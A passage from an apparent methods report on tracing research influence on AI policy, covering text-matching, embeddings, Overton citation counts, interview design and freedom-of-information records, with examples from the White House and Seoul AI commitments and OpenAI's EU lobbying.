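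Researchers can also copy wording from officials or companies, and dated drafts are the best protection against mistaking such a match for influence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, is unusually easy to check. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), three drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final version on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set a deadline of 30 March for written feedback. A phrase could have come from that feedback only if it first appeared in the July text.

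Comparing a research paper with the wrong version of a bill can hide a real match. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act began as six pages on home ownership for members of the armed services and ended as 906 pages on health care. Comparing a health proposal with the bill as introduced would have missed any wording the proposal shared with the final law.

### Matching by meaning

Alignment works poorly when a drafter paraphrases. Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, had people sort 4,721 pairs of subsections from bills in Congress into five classes, from identical to unrelated. A classifier based on Smith-Waterman alignment scores got an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 37.7 out of 100, while three language models, all small by today's standards, got between 74 and 77.

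Extra training on artificial examples raised the best F1 to 79.9, but F1 was only 51.9 for "partially related" pairs, which share one or two policy ideas and differ in everything else. A research paper paired with a provision would usually belong to this class.

Semantic matching usually starts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces for passages, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. A program can compare millions of embeddings quickly. However, "companies should publish their test results" and "companies should keep their test results private" may have similar embeddings because they concern the same subject. Researchers therefore use embeddings to find possible matches, then check each pair with a slower model that processes both passages together.

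*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to American rulemaking, in which a federal agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and considers them before issuing the final rule. Its collection covers 44 agencies and 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026. Because all three kinds of document are available, an analyst can look for wording that was missing from the proposal but appeared in a comment and then in the final rule.

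Embeddings alone gave an F1 of 0.49 (on a scale of 0 to 1), and adding a model that takes both passages as input raised it to 0.69. A large language model then evaluated the remaining pairs. In a test on a 2017 internet regulation proceeding in which the agency had cited individual comments, the method recovered 88% of the known links between comments and responses.

They also classified 1,000 cases in which a comment matched a provision that the agency had changed or added. The model's labels were as follows:

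| Relation between comment and final rule | Share |
|---|---|
| The rule adopts specific phrasing from the comment | 13.8% |
| The rule addresses the concern in the agency's own words | 15.8% |
| Same topic, with no sign of influence | 35.0% |
| The agency rejected the suggestion | 35.4% |

In a test sample, a human reviewer confirmed 80% of the 51 cases that the model had labeled as adopted phrasing. But the reviewer also found adopted phrasing in most of the 19 cases that the model had put in other categories. Either the model misses many cases, or the reviewer, who saw the shared words highlighted, was too quick to see borrowing. The 13.8% figure is therefore a rough estimate.

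One of the matches that looked strongest shows why a person should read the texts. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed restricting an area of airspace on weekdays. A commenter objected that the area would be active fewer than 36 days a year, so a temporary restriction would be more suitable. The final rule limited activation to 36 days a year, a figure that was not in the proposed text. However, the commenter was describing the planned use, not suggesting a limit. The number may have come from the agency or from whoever had asked for the airspace, in which case the comment and the rule shared a source.

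Earlier research gives less reason to expect influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that computational studies of large numbers of comments have found, at best, weak associations between what commenters ask for and what final rules contain. Both findings could be right, since an agency can adopt a commenter's wording on a detail while refusing the main request.

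Researchers have to validate their methods indirectly when no record of true links exists. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) matched lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches, then compared the results with records of meetings and of who had shared whose posts on Twitter. Its best method scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. However, meetings and shared posts show contact and sympathy, and a member may meet a group because they already agree. *Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart, 2024) measured lobbying success in EU regulations with both plagiarism detection and GPT-4. Using both is sensible because plagiarism detection can catch copying and GPT-4 can catch paraphrase.

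Comparisons with AI policy texts have been looser. The White House received about 10,000 comments before publishing its AI Action Plan in July 2025. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compared the themes of the plan with those of the 755 comments that came from organizations. The plan matched calls for AI education, energy infrastructure and public-private collaboration, but not requests for privacy legislation and guidance on copyright. Few organizations had asked for the plan's campaign against "woke AI".

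IAPP gives no error rate, and matching themes are weak evidence of influence. The plan's section on education cited two executive orders that the president had already signed, so the administration had its own reasons to include the subject. The comments are more useful for finding other organizations that made the same proposal. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) introduced a tool for analysing the recommendations in the comments, which could help an assessor count those organizations.

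### Setting a baseline

A similarity score means little until the assessor knows what score an unconnected document would get. The assessor can find this out by comparing the policy with control documents that could not have influenced it, such as submissions that arrived too late or papers that nobody outside the author's organization saw until after the policy was final. Papers written after the policy was announced are less suitable because their authors may have borrowed from it.

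Suppose a GovAI paper's best alignment with a provision scores 24, the score for eight matching words in a row. The assessor collects 40 control papers of similar length on AI safety, and six of them score 24 or more. The assessor counts the GovAI paper as one of the group so that the estimate can't be zero, which gives a false-positive rate of 7/41, or 0.17. If a paper that had influenced the provision would score this high 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.17, or about 2.3. The match would then raise confidence that the paper influenced the provision from 0.5 to 0.70.

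This result depends heavily on the choice of controls. If the assessor had used 40 papers on drug regulation and none had reached 24, the false-positive rate would have been 1/41 and the likelihood ratio about 16. But papers on drug regulation are unlikely to discuss testing AI models, so this comparison would show only that the GovAI paper and the provision were about the same subject. Length also matters, because a longer paper is more likely to contain a matching phrase.

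Spangher and colleagues' data offer another kind of baseline: a comment's wording appeared in the rule 74% of the time when the agency said it agreed with the comment, and 2.6% of the time when it disagreed. The gap suggests that the method detects a real signal. But 2.6% can't serve as the false-positive rate for a research institute, because comments that an agency rejects often ask for the opposite of what it does, whereas the organizations that are hard to rule out as alternatives to GovAI wanted the same provision.

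The assessor should also check that the method can find known cases of copying. A method that misses the Seoul preamble's reuse of the White House list is too weak to be useful on the AI commitments.

### Short texts and distinctive wording

Software designed for long passages is poorly suited to the AI commitments, because a whole provision may be only a sentence or a short paragraph. Smith and colleagues looked for reused text of about 100 words or more, and Kim and colleagues excluded subsections of 30 words or fewer because they were too short to compare reliably.

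Negotiation removes even more of the original wording. An official might compress 30 pages of research into one sentence, which lawyers for seven companies then revise. The lawyers have reason to replace "must" with "will work toward", narrow the range of models covered and remove terms that could create a legal obligation. The idea could therefore come from a paper even if the final text shares no five consecutive words with it.

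The absence of a long match is almost no evidence against influence. If a long match would appear in 5% of cases where a paper had influenced a provision and in 0.1% of cases where it had not, failing to find one would lower confidence that the paper had influence only from 0.5 to 0.49. Finding one would raise it to 0.98, so searching for a long match is a smoking-gun test.

Smaller features, such as a newly coined term, an odd numerical threshold or an unusual combination of topics, are more likely to survive negotiation. To judge how distinctive a term is, the assessor should search for it in everything published before the first policy draft that contains it, including company documents, government reports and work in neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity. If the term appears only in the paper, the match is strong evidence that the drafters had encountered the paper or someone who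 had read it. However, the term may have been common in private memos, which the search can't cover.

Someone who has not read the provision should list the paper's unusual features in advance, so that nobody picks features because they match. Suppose the list has ten features, each with a 3% chance of appearing in the provision by accident. If these chances are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one feature will appear by accident, but only about a 3% chance that two or more will.

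The order of a list can also be informative. Eight items can appear in 40,320 orders, so if every order were equally likely, the Seoul drafters would have been very unlikely to match the White House order by chance, even if the wording had been completely different. Often, though, some orders are more likely than others. "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" is the conventional order for those weapons, and many writers put the most serious risk first. A shared order is better evidence when it follows no obvious logic, or when the list includes an item that most writers on the subject leave out.

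## Counting and reading citations in policy documents

A citation is more direct evidence than shared wording that a drafter had seen a paper, because the drafter names it. Software can count citations across millions of policy documents. But officials also cite research that had no effect on them, sometimes to justify a decision they have already made, and they use research that they never cite. Citation counts are therefore mainly useful for finding the passages that cite a paper, so that someone can read them.

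### How Overton collects citations

Overton, probably the largest index of policy documents, launched in 2019. According to Szomszor and Adie (2022), its software crawls the websites of selected organizations, including governments, international bodies, think tanks and charities. It extracts each document's title, authors and date, then looks for references. It counts a reference as scholarly only if the cited work has a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles. It records references to other policy documents separately. Adie works for Overton, whose owner paid for the study.

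The study covered about 4.5 million documents, and Overton's index has since grown to more than 13 million. Coverage is uneven, and American sources dominate. China is second only to the United States in academic articles but ranked eighth for policy documents, so Overton is a poor guide to what Chinese officials read. Nearly all the Japanese documents come from government bodies. More than 80% of the documents from France and Japan are in the local language, so an assessor may need a translator to read the citing sentence.

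The type of document matters even more. Overton could extract no scholarly references from 88% of the 4.9 million PDFs, while the 4.4% with ten or more contained 89% of all the references. A paper's citation count therefore depends mostly on whether the writers of long, academic-style reports cited it. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) points out that citations may show attention only from the people who write policy documents, who aren't necessarily policymakers.

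The DOI rule is a particular problem for think tanks because many of their reports don't have DOIs. Overton can still index such a report as a policy document, but someone who downloads only the scholarly references will miss any citations of it.

According to *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022), policy documents in Overton cite about 5% of the articles with a DOI in Scopus, a large index of academic literature, so even one citation puts a paper in a small minority. That means less for a think tank, which writes its papers for officials. It would be fairer to compare its papers with those similar institutes published in the same year. In computer science, there may be too few cited articles for a good comparison. Szomszor and Adie looked for at least 250 cited articles per subject and year, and found that many in only 28% of the subject-year combinations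 in computer science, compared with 95% in economics.

Researchers outside Overton have since studied the index, but the climate paper and *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) both used data that the company supplied. Researchers can't tell from that data which documents Overton failed to collect. To find those, they need an independently compiled list of documents.

### What a crawler would miss

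Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018), in *Does citation matter?*, compiled such a list for one policy, the year before Overton launched. They looked for every document on childhood obesity that government agencies in New South Wales, Australia, produced between 2000 and 2015. They obtained 86 by searching current and archived websites, following mentions from one document to the next, consulting current and former officials, and asking the health ministry for missing documents.

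| Feature | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available | 62 | 72% |
| Contained references of any kind | 54 | 63% |
| Cited obesity research | 40 | 47% |
| Cited peer-reviewed obesity research | 27 | 31% |
| Cited peer-reviewed obesity research and publicly available | 21 | 24% |

A crawler could have found at most 21 of the 27 documents that cited peer-reviewed research. It might have found fewer, because 22 of the 54 documents with references had them scattered through footnotes and hyperlinks instead of in one list. The researchers also didn't seek cabinet papers or ministerial briefings, which were likely to be confidential and may have been closer to the decisions.

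Some documents used research without citing it. A tender for a parenting programme mentioned promising results from randomized trials in the state but did not identify the trials. Other documents cited a review but none of the studies in it. An assessor should therefore also check the references in the reviews and reports that a policy document cites.

The documents cited 263 peer-reviewed publications and 94 non-peer-reviewed ones, but more documents cited non-peer-reviewed work (36) than peer-reviewed work (27). The state's own health bodies had commissioned or funded almost all the local reports among the non-peer-reviewed publications, and Newson and colleagues thought commissioned research had been particularly influential. In one submission, the government acknowledged copying passages word for word from the reports of a research centre it funded. But a ministry that wants a review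 can usually hire someone else to write it, so such influence may not pass the but-for test.

Newson and colleagues concluded that a citation shows a document's writers had access to the research and found it relevant, but not that the research affected the policy. Only one person coded the documents. They concern one subject in one state, so the percentages may be different elsewhere.

### Do citation counts track influence?

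Szomszor and Adie compared Overton's counts with what researchers had told their funders about 67,702 British projects. The correlation between a project's citations in Overton and the number of policy influences its researchers reported was 0.42, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It fell to 0.32 when they counted only the reported influences that were citations, although these should have matched Overton's records better. This second correlation varied by funder, from 0.17 for environmental research to 0.70 for social science. Part of the relationship may reflect project size, since a large project has more papers to cite and more activities to report.

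Szomszor and Adie also used 6,637 case studies that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment in 2014 as evidence of impact beyond academia. Expert panels had scored these, but only average results for each university and subject were public. The share of top scores correlated with high citation rates at up to 0.52 in economics and 0.47 in social work and social policy. The relationship was not statistically significant in history or in politics and international studies. These maximums somewhat overstate the relationship, because they tried three definitions of a high citation rate and the best one varied by subject. The case studies also covered every kind of impact, so a weak correlation doesn't show that citations are a bad measure of policy influence in particular.

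Library Learning Space (2025) describes a closer comparison of case studies from the 2021 assessment, in social work and history. Two researchers chose nine universities in each subject from the top, middle and bottom of the impact scores. They searched Overton for citations of each case study's lead author and underlying research, then checked whether the university had used those citations in its account of impact or its supporting evidence. This design can identify citations that a university overlooked. It can't establish whether the research changed a policy, because it compares Overton with the university's own account.

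### Who does the citing

A paper's citation count also depends on who controls the institutions that might cite it. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) used Overton to study 49,345 documents from US congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, its documents contained an average of 196 more scientific citations in the following two-year term, an increase too large to be explained by changes in the available research.

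The two sides also cited different papers. Of the papers cited at least twice in committee documents, 31% were cited by both parties, compared with the 59% that Furnas and colleagues would have expected if party made no difference. For think tanks, the figures were 21% and 51%. The gap remained when Furnas and colleagues compared documents on the same subject. For example, the left-of-centre Urban Institute and the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute each published a document on the minimum wage. The two documents cited 62 papers in total, only one of which appeared in both.

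One explanation is that authors choose research to suit a position they already hold. Another is that the two sides care about different effects. The Urban Institute cited work on how a minimum wage affects income distribution, while the other institute cited work almost entirely on employment. Furnas and colleagues leave the task of separating "substantive" from "strategic" citations to future research.

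Congressional committee documents include the prepared statements of witnesses. An outside expert who cites a paper in a statement can therefore add to its count of congressional citations, even if no member or staffer has opened the paper.

### Reading a citation

To find out what a citation is worth, an assessor can take four steps:

1. Find it. Search for the paper's title, authors, DOI and web address, and use the original document where possible. For example, the text version of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108* leaves out the material submitted for the record, so a search of that version would miss any citations there.
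2. Read the sentence it supports and the surrounding paragraph, and note who wrote the document and when.
3. Classify it as the source of a recommendation, as background, or as decoration.
4. Check whether the citing body made the decision in question, and whether it cited the paper before or after deciding.

The Australian documents include all three types of citation. The state's plan for Go4Fun, a programme for overweight children, said that the programme was adapted from an existing one and cited research on it, which makes that research the source of a recommendation. Background citations support statements about the problem. The two most widely cited publications, which appeared in eight documents each, were cited as background, and Newson and colleagues suspected that officials sometimes repeated such citations because earlier documents had used them. A citation is decoration if deleting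 it would leave the case for the policy unchanged. One government submission cited a source for the cut-off points for overweight and underweight children, although the cut-off points had little to do with its position.

Other citations are harder to classify. The Go4Fun plan also cited a 1988 study to support its claim that parents' involvement was crucial. The study might have shaped the programme, or an official might have looked for a reference after designing it. Without other evidence, the assessor should classify the citation as background.

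The likelihood ratio depends on the type of citation. Suppose a document names a paper as the source of a measure in 15% of cases where the paper influenced the measure, and in 1% of cases where it did not. Finding such a statement would raise confidence in the paper's influence from 0.5 to 0.94, and not finding one would lower it only to 0.46. If the figures for a background citation were 40% and 25%, finding one would raise confidence from 0.5 to only 0.62.

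### Three citations of "Frontier AI Regulation"

In its annual report for 2023, GovAI said that expert witnesses had cited "Frontier AI Regulation" before both houses of Congress, and that the interim international report on AI safety also cited it. GovAI linked to all three documents.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave the House testimony. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2023) lists him as one of five witnesses at a hearing on 6 December 2023. The passage containing the citation praises President Biden's executive order on AI, which required safety tests of the most powerful models. After discussing forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well as people, Hammond (2023) concluded in *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond*, "Focused attention on AGI-specific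 risks is thus fully justified." The footnote to that sentence cites the paper. This is a background citation because it supports a judgement about which risks deserve attention, not a particular measure. By the time of the hearing, the executive order was already in force and the White House commitments were more than four months old.

The Senate witness was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who testified on 25 July 2023, four days after the White House announcement. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) links to the paper, without giving its title or authors, on a page of suggested policies, including licences for companies with highly capable systems, registration of large models, and documentation of safety analysis. This citation comes closer to showing where a recommendation came from, but a link alone doesn't show whether Bengio took a proposal from the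 paper or added the paper as support for one.

The citation also doesn't show that the paper had reached people without close ties to its authors. Bengio had co-written "Model evaluation for extreme risks" with GovAI staff that spring, and in his testimony he thanked Noam Kolt, who co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation", for feedback. The citation would be more relevant to a claim about legislation than to one about the commitments, which the subcommittee was not considering. Its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said that the aim was to develop an agile body to oversee AI, and Bengio asked for regulation that went "beyond voluntary guidelines".

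The third document is the interim version of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024. Although 75 experts contributed, Bengio chaired it, so its citation of the paper is not fully independent of the one in the Senate. According to the UK government, the interim report only summarizes evidence, so a citation in it could be background for a policy but not the source of a recommendation. The report came out in the same month as the Seoul commitments, so it could have affected them only if their drafters had seen it early.

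GovAI claims only that people cited the paper, and the two testimonies confirm this. But all three documents appeared after the White House commitments, so none can have carried the paper's ideas into those commitments. GovAI also wrote that another of its papers, on open-sourcing AI models, "is referenced in the EU AI Act trilogue", the closed negotiations among the European Union's institutions. It gave no link, so readers can't check what the reference supports.

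### Documents without references

The White House and Seoul commitments cite no research, so a search for citations in them would miss even a paper that shaped the text. Finding no citation is equally likely whether or not a paper had influence (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it should not change the assessor's confidence about any paper, including those from rival institutes.

Other documents from the same period are worth searching instead:

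| Document | What a citation in it could show |
|---|---|
| American agencies' requests for comment on AI policy, spring 2023 | Which papers officials knew before the White House commitments |
| The UK's "Emerging processes", October 2023 | Which papers British officials knew almost seven months before Seoul |
| The safety policies that six companies published, October 2023 | Which papers company staff knew before Seoul |
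| The frameworks that companies published after Seoul | How they interpreted their promises, but not where the promises came from |

"Emerging processes" is probably the best document to check first for the Seoul commitments, because the British government co-hosted that summit and the document covers responsible capability scaling, which the White House list lacks. The assessor should check its formal references, its links and any organizations it names. If it cited a GovAI paper beside the passage on risk thresholds, that would show that British officials knew of the paper before the summit, though they might have cited it only as an example of existing thinking. If the same passage cited a company's own policy, that would support the rival explanation that the idea came from the company.

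## Interviewing participants and obtaining internal records

Since the commitments cite no sources, an assessor tracing a clause's origin has to ask the people who negotiated it or find the records they kept. Participants forget, and many have a reason to exaggerate or play down someone's role. Records are better evidence of dates and wording, but officials and companies release few of them and rarely write down why they changed a sentence.

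### Whom to interview

The most useful person to interview is usually the one who edited the draft. A minister or chief executive can explain why a pledge was attractive, but may never have seen the version that first mentioned outside testers.

| Interviewee | What they may know | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who edited the draft | When each wording arrived, and from whom | May want the text to look like the government's own work |
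| Company policy staff | What the company offered, resisted or already did | May prefer to say that the company volunteered |
| The research organization | Who received its work, and when | Gains from a finding of influence |
| Competing institutes | Who else was making the same proposal | May want the credit themselves |
| Groups whose proposals failed | What officials rejected, and when they stopped taking suggestions | May exaggerate the access that others had |

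Assessors easily overlook participants who did not get the policy they wanted. The Future of Life Institute, for example, wanted a pause in AI training and did not get it. Its staff have no claim to credit for outside red-teaming to defend, and they may know which other groups officials were listening to.

The UK's AI Safety Institute is an obvious place to look for the people who drafted the Seoul summit commitments. Ilott and Leung write in *Our First Year* that at the summit "we secured commitments from 16 AI companies". Because they are claiming credit, the assessor should also interview South Korean officials and the companies. For events in mid-2023, there may be few British witnesses with technical knowledge. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the technology department had only one AI researcher that June.

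Dür warns in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) that researchers tend to interview whoever is most available. In studies of the European Union, these are often Commission officials in Brussels, who may have a stake in one version of events. In the AI case, GovAI's staff are probably the easiest to reach and the companies' lawyers the hardest. The assessor should list the interviewees before contacting anyone and publish how many in each group refused.

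### The order of the questions

An interviewer who opens by asking whether GovAI's survey influenced the clause has already suggested an answer. It is better to go from the general to the particular:

1. **Open recall.** Ask how the first provision came to cover outsiders, who suggested the words, and which documents the interviewee had open while working on them. Don't name any organization.
2. **Named organizations.** Read out a list of companies, agencies and institutes, with GovAI somewhere in the middle. Ask what each one proposed and what changed as a result.
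3. **Proposals that could not have mattered.** Ask the same questions about papers that appeared after the text was final.
4. **Documents.** Ask for the particular draft, e-mail or calendar entry that would confirm what the interviewee has said.

Unprompted answers are much stronger evidence than prompted ones. Suppose an official would mention the survey unprompted in 30% of cases where it had led to the clause, and in 3% of cases where it had not. An unprompted mention then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the official would say yes to a direct question in 80% and 40% of those cases, respectively, the ratio for a "yes" is only 2. The interviewer can no longer get an unprompted answer after naming GovAI.

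The third step measures how readily interviewees credit a paper with influence it didn't have. For the White House commitments, the interviewer could ask about later papers, such as the UK's "Emerging processes", published three months afterwards, or GovAI's report on open-sourcing AI models, which came out that September. Suppose twelve interviewees each answer questions about two such papers, and they credit the paper with some influence in 6 of the 24 answers. That suggests a false-positive rate of 0.25. If interviewees would credit a paper that had mattered in 75% of cases, one interviewee's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises confidence from 0.5 to 0.75. If they had given false credit in only one of the 24 answers, the same "yes" would raise it to 0.95.

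Some people who credit a later paper are being polite, and others have confused the dates. Either could also lead people to credit the survey wrongly, so the false-positive rate should include both. The check works only if the later papers are as well known and well liked as the survey, which is a good reason to include one by GovAI.

"Was GovAI influential?" is a poor interview question at any stage, because people disagree about what "influential" means. Dür describes a case study that rated an oil companies' forum as not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Yet the forum had successfully opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills and got decisions moved to the international level, as it wanted. Two officials could likewise remember the same events and give opposite answers. Interviewers can avoid this problem by asking what a clause said before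 and after GovAI's involvement.

The interviewer should also record how each person knows what they say. Coffman and Reed's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* describes an exercise in which advocates rate politicians' support for a policy and then their own confidence in that rating. The lowest confidence score is for a guess based on third-hand or unreliable information, and the highest is for direct contact or a trusted source. An assessor could use the same scale for interviews about a clause, so that a senior official repeating what colleagues said would score lower than a junior official who had typed the change.

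### Interviews that conceal their focus

The bellwether interview extends open recall. The Harvard Family Research Project developed it to evaluate the Packard Foundation's grants for universal preschool in California. Bellwethers are influential people whose jobs require them to follow many areas of policy. The evaluators tell them the general subject but not the specific policy of interest.

The Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* explains that the Californian bellwethers knew they would be discussing education policy for children. The interviewer first asked which three issues of any kind were at the top of the state's agenda, so if preschool came up, the interviewer had not raised it. Later questions narrowed to preschool, its supporters and opponents, and its chances of adoption within five years.

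Coffman and Reed advise that at least half the sample should have no special connection to the issue. If such people know about it, they are more likely to have learned of it through advocacy than through personal experience. The evaluators interviewed 40 bellwethers in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008 to see whether the issue had moved up the agenda. None of the bellwethers came from groups that the foundation funded.

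This design suits claims of conceptual influence. For example, interviews with bellwethers in January and July 2023 could have shown whether they had come to see outside testing of AI models as normal. The design is much less useful for explaining where a clause came from, because bellwethers with no connection to AI policy cannot say who drafted the first provision, and a rise in awareness might be due to ChatGPT or another institute.

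Concealing the focus from the negotiators is still worthwhile. The interviewer can truthfully say that the subject is how the commitments came to be written, and wait until the second stage to mention GovAI. But an evaluator working for GovAI could not hide the focus without also hiding who was paying, which would be deceptive. An evaluator whose client funds several institutes can name the client without revealing the focus.

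### Comparing three accounts

Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren proposed a method that they called EAR, after its three parts. Dür summarizes these as the actor's perception of its own influence (ego), the perceptions of other key players (alter), and the researcher's analysis, which uses process tracing. Applied to the survey, it might produce answers like these:

| Account | Source | Hypothetical answer |
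|---|---|---|
| Ego | GovAI's staff | The survey persuaded an official to add outsiders |
| Alter | The official and two companies | A company suggested it, and the survey helped to justify it |
| Researcher | Drafts and e-mails | The company's message arrived on 2 June, the survey on 5 June and the new clause on 7 June |

The three accounts differ on where the idea came from, but all are consistent with the narrower claim that the survey made the clause easier to defend. The assessor could then look for a message in which the official used the survey to persuade a colleague.

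Dür asks what a researcher should do when the parts disagree, but gives no general answer. A majority vote would be a mistake, since the official and the companies may have discussed the story. It is safer to ask what each witness could observe. For example, GovAI's staff know when they sent the survey, but they learned of its effect from somebody else, if at all.

Verschuren and Arts later suggested comparing actors in pairs. For each pair, the researcher determines whose preferred outcome was closer to the final decision, then removes credit for successes that had other causes. With 15 actors, this requires 105 comparisons. Actors with extreme positions also score low under this method, however far they moved the result. Dür thinks this may be why the United States scored well below the EU and Japan, and only slightly above the oil-exporting countries, when Verschuren and Arts applied the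 method to the 1992 climate convention. A campaign for a pause would also score low, even if it had made officials more willing to ask for outside testing.

### Influence by reputation

Surveys can collect many people's perceptions of influence at once, which political scientists call attributed influence. Respondents may rate their own organization, rate others, or serve as expert observers. The method is fairly simple, and a single answer can reflect private lobbying, public campaigns and personal connections. But Dür finds a different bias in each of these three approaches.

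Groups may exaggerate their own influence to impress members, or understate it to keep opponents from organizing against them. When they rate one another, they may lack information or answer strategically. In European trade policy, campaigning organizations and business lobbyists each complained of having little influence compared with the other. Expert observers tend to generalize from famous cases and to assume that large companies are powerful. They may also have read the academic studies that a researcher hopes to check their answers against.

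*Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (Rich, 2004) contains the best-known ratings of American think tanks, based on surveys of congressional staff and journalists. It reports which think tanks respondents considered most influential in 1993 and 1997, and compares how different groups rated the Brookings Institution and the Heritage Foundation. The 1997 survey also covered credibility and ideology. Separating influence from credibility is sensible, because a member of Congress might use a report from a sympathetic institute without thinking it especially rigorous.

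These ratings are a reasonable guide to which organizations congressional staff notice. They are weak evidence of influence on any one decision, since a respondent has to average over many issues. Republicans also took control of Congress between the two dates, so a change in a think tank's rating could reflect a change in whose views mattered there. Journalists may partly be rating visibility. Rich found that during the early 2002 debate over welfare reform, the Washington Post referred to four think tanks 12 times on that subject and to four universities with well-known welfare scholars only twice. Besides the survey, Rich drew on 135 in-depth interviews and on case studies of health care, telecommunications and tax policy.

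A similar survey of AI officials might find that GovAI had a strong reputation. That finding would make it more plausible that someone read the May 2023 survey. But it would be only weak evidence that the May 2023 survey changed the clause, because the finding would be almost as likely if the survey had had no effect on the clause.

### How wrong are participants?

In *Ego versus Alter*, Delreux and Ohler measured one kind of error by asking delegates to three sets of United Nations environmental negotiations in 2018 and 2019 to rate the EU and other parties from 1 to 5. They received 659 replies. The researchers expected the EU's own delegates to rate the EU more generously than other delegates did.

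| Rating of the EU | EU delegates | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition, average | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Ambition, share giving the top score | 59.2% | 51.7% |
| Diplomatic activity, average | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Diplomatic activity, share giving the top score | 82% | 61.1% |
| Influence, average | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Influence, share giving the top score | about 61% | about 61% |

The EU's delegates rated it as more active than other delegates did, but they did not rate its achievements higher. This is mildly reassuring for researchers who have to rely on an organization's own account. However, both groups gave scores so near the maximum that there was little room for difference, and their agreement may only reflect a shared impression that the EU is powerful. The EU's delegates also had no grant that depended on their answers. About 29% of the EU delegates who received the survey completed it, compared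 with 19% of the others.

Delreux and Ohler cite a survey that found a larger gap at climate conferences, where most European respondents recognized the EU as a leader but only about a third of African respondents did. The size of the error therefore seems to vary with the setting, so an assessor should measure it in each case by asking about proposals that could not have mattered.

Dür lists several errors of memory but doesn't estimate their size. People forget, read later knowledge back into the past, and turn unconnected events into a story. All three are likely in the AI case. An official interviewed in 2026 knows that outside testing became standard and that GovAI grew more prominent, and may remember its survey as more important than it seemed in June 2023. Early interviews help by reducing forgetting. Coffman and Reed describe "intense period debriefs", which Innovation Network, an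 evaluation organization, developed after a burst of activity on American immigration reform in spring 2006. Advocates had no time for interviews during the burst, so the evaluators arranged to question them shortly after such periods. The assessor would need to do the same with officials.

Out of courtesy, interviewees usually give too much credit to whoever commissioned the interview. Concern for status can bias their answers in either direction. Dür quotes Burdett Loomis and Allan Cigler's observation that interest groups claim impact while decision-makers just as loudly claim to be free of outside influence, but an official may also want to be seen listening to experts. A statement against the speaker's interest is therefore stronger evidence, such as a rival institute's admission that GovAI had an idea first.

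Confidentiality can make participants more candid, but it makes it hard for readers to judge how reliable they are. A workable compromise is to publish each person's role, whether they saw the drafts, and which groups they might want to please. The interviewer and participant should agree on these terms before the interview. Contracts or official duties will prevent some participants from talking at all, likely including people who saw the drafts.

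### What records add

A complete set of drafts can show to within a few days when a clause was added, which interviews years later seldom can. Tracked changes may also show who entered it, although the name could belong to an assistant typing up comments from a meeting. E-mails show what somebody sent and sometimes how the recipient reacted. Meeting logs record who met and when, but usually not what they said. In a good interview, a participant can connect these records, for instance by explaining that a comment marked "per Tuesday's call" referred to a request from a company.

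Freedom-of-information laws help with only some of the AI records, and they don't cover the companies. The public can't request White House records until five years after a president leaves office, which is January 2030 for the Biden administration. American agencies such as NIST are covered now, but they can withhold confidential commercial information and internal deliberations, often including drafts. A release might therefore include an institute's e-mails but not a company's proposal, and make the institute look more important than it was. Britain's law covers the technology department, but has an exemption for policy-making, which officials must weigh against the public interest.

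The research organization's own e-mail is the easiest place to start. If GovAI e-mailed the survey to a drafter, it should have a copy of the message. The assessor should ask for every message sent to government and company addresses over a fixed period, because a few favorable messages chosen by GovAI would be much weaker evidence.

### OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act

In June 2023 TIME reported on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels over the EU's AI Act, using documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. The documents are unusual in showing both OpenAI's access to officials and the wording it sent them. The record of a June 2022 meeting shows that OpenAI discussed its concerns about the Act with Commission officials, and a white paper it sent to European officials that September shows what it wanted changed.

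One proposed amendment to the EU's AI Act would have classed systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. OpenAI asked officials to drop it, arguing that the Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content were enough. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment.

The white paper identifies a specific change and predates the Parliament's text, so it is much better evidence than a record of a meeting alone. But it went to officials in the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, and the documents don't show how it affected the Parliament's negotiators. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose systems. To establish that OpenAI's request caused the change, an assessor would need the Parliament's internal drafts or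 an interview with someone who worked on that article.

If a company's lobbying documents can leave this much open, a research institute's list of meetings will leave more.

### GovAI's access to governments

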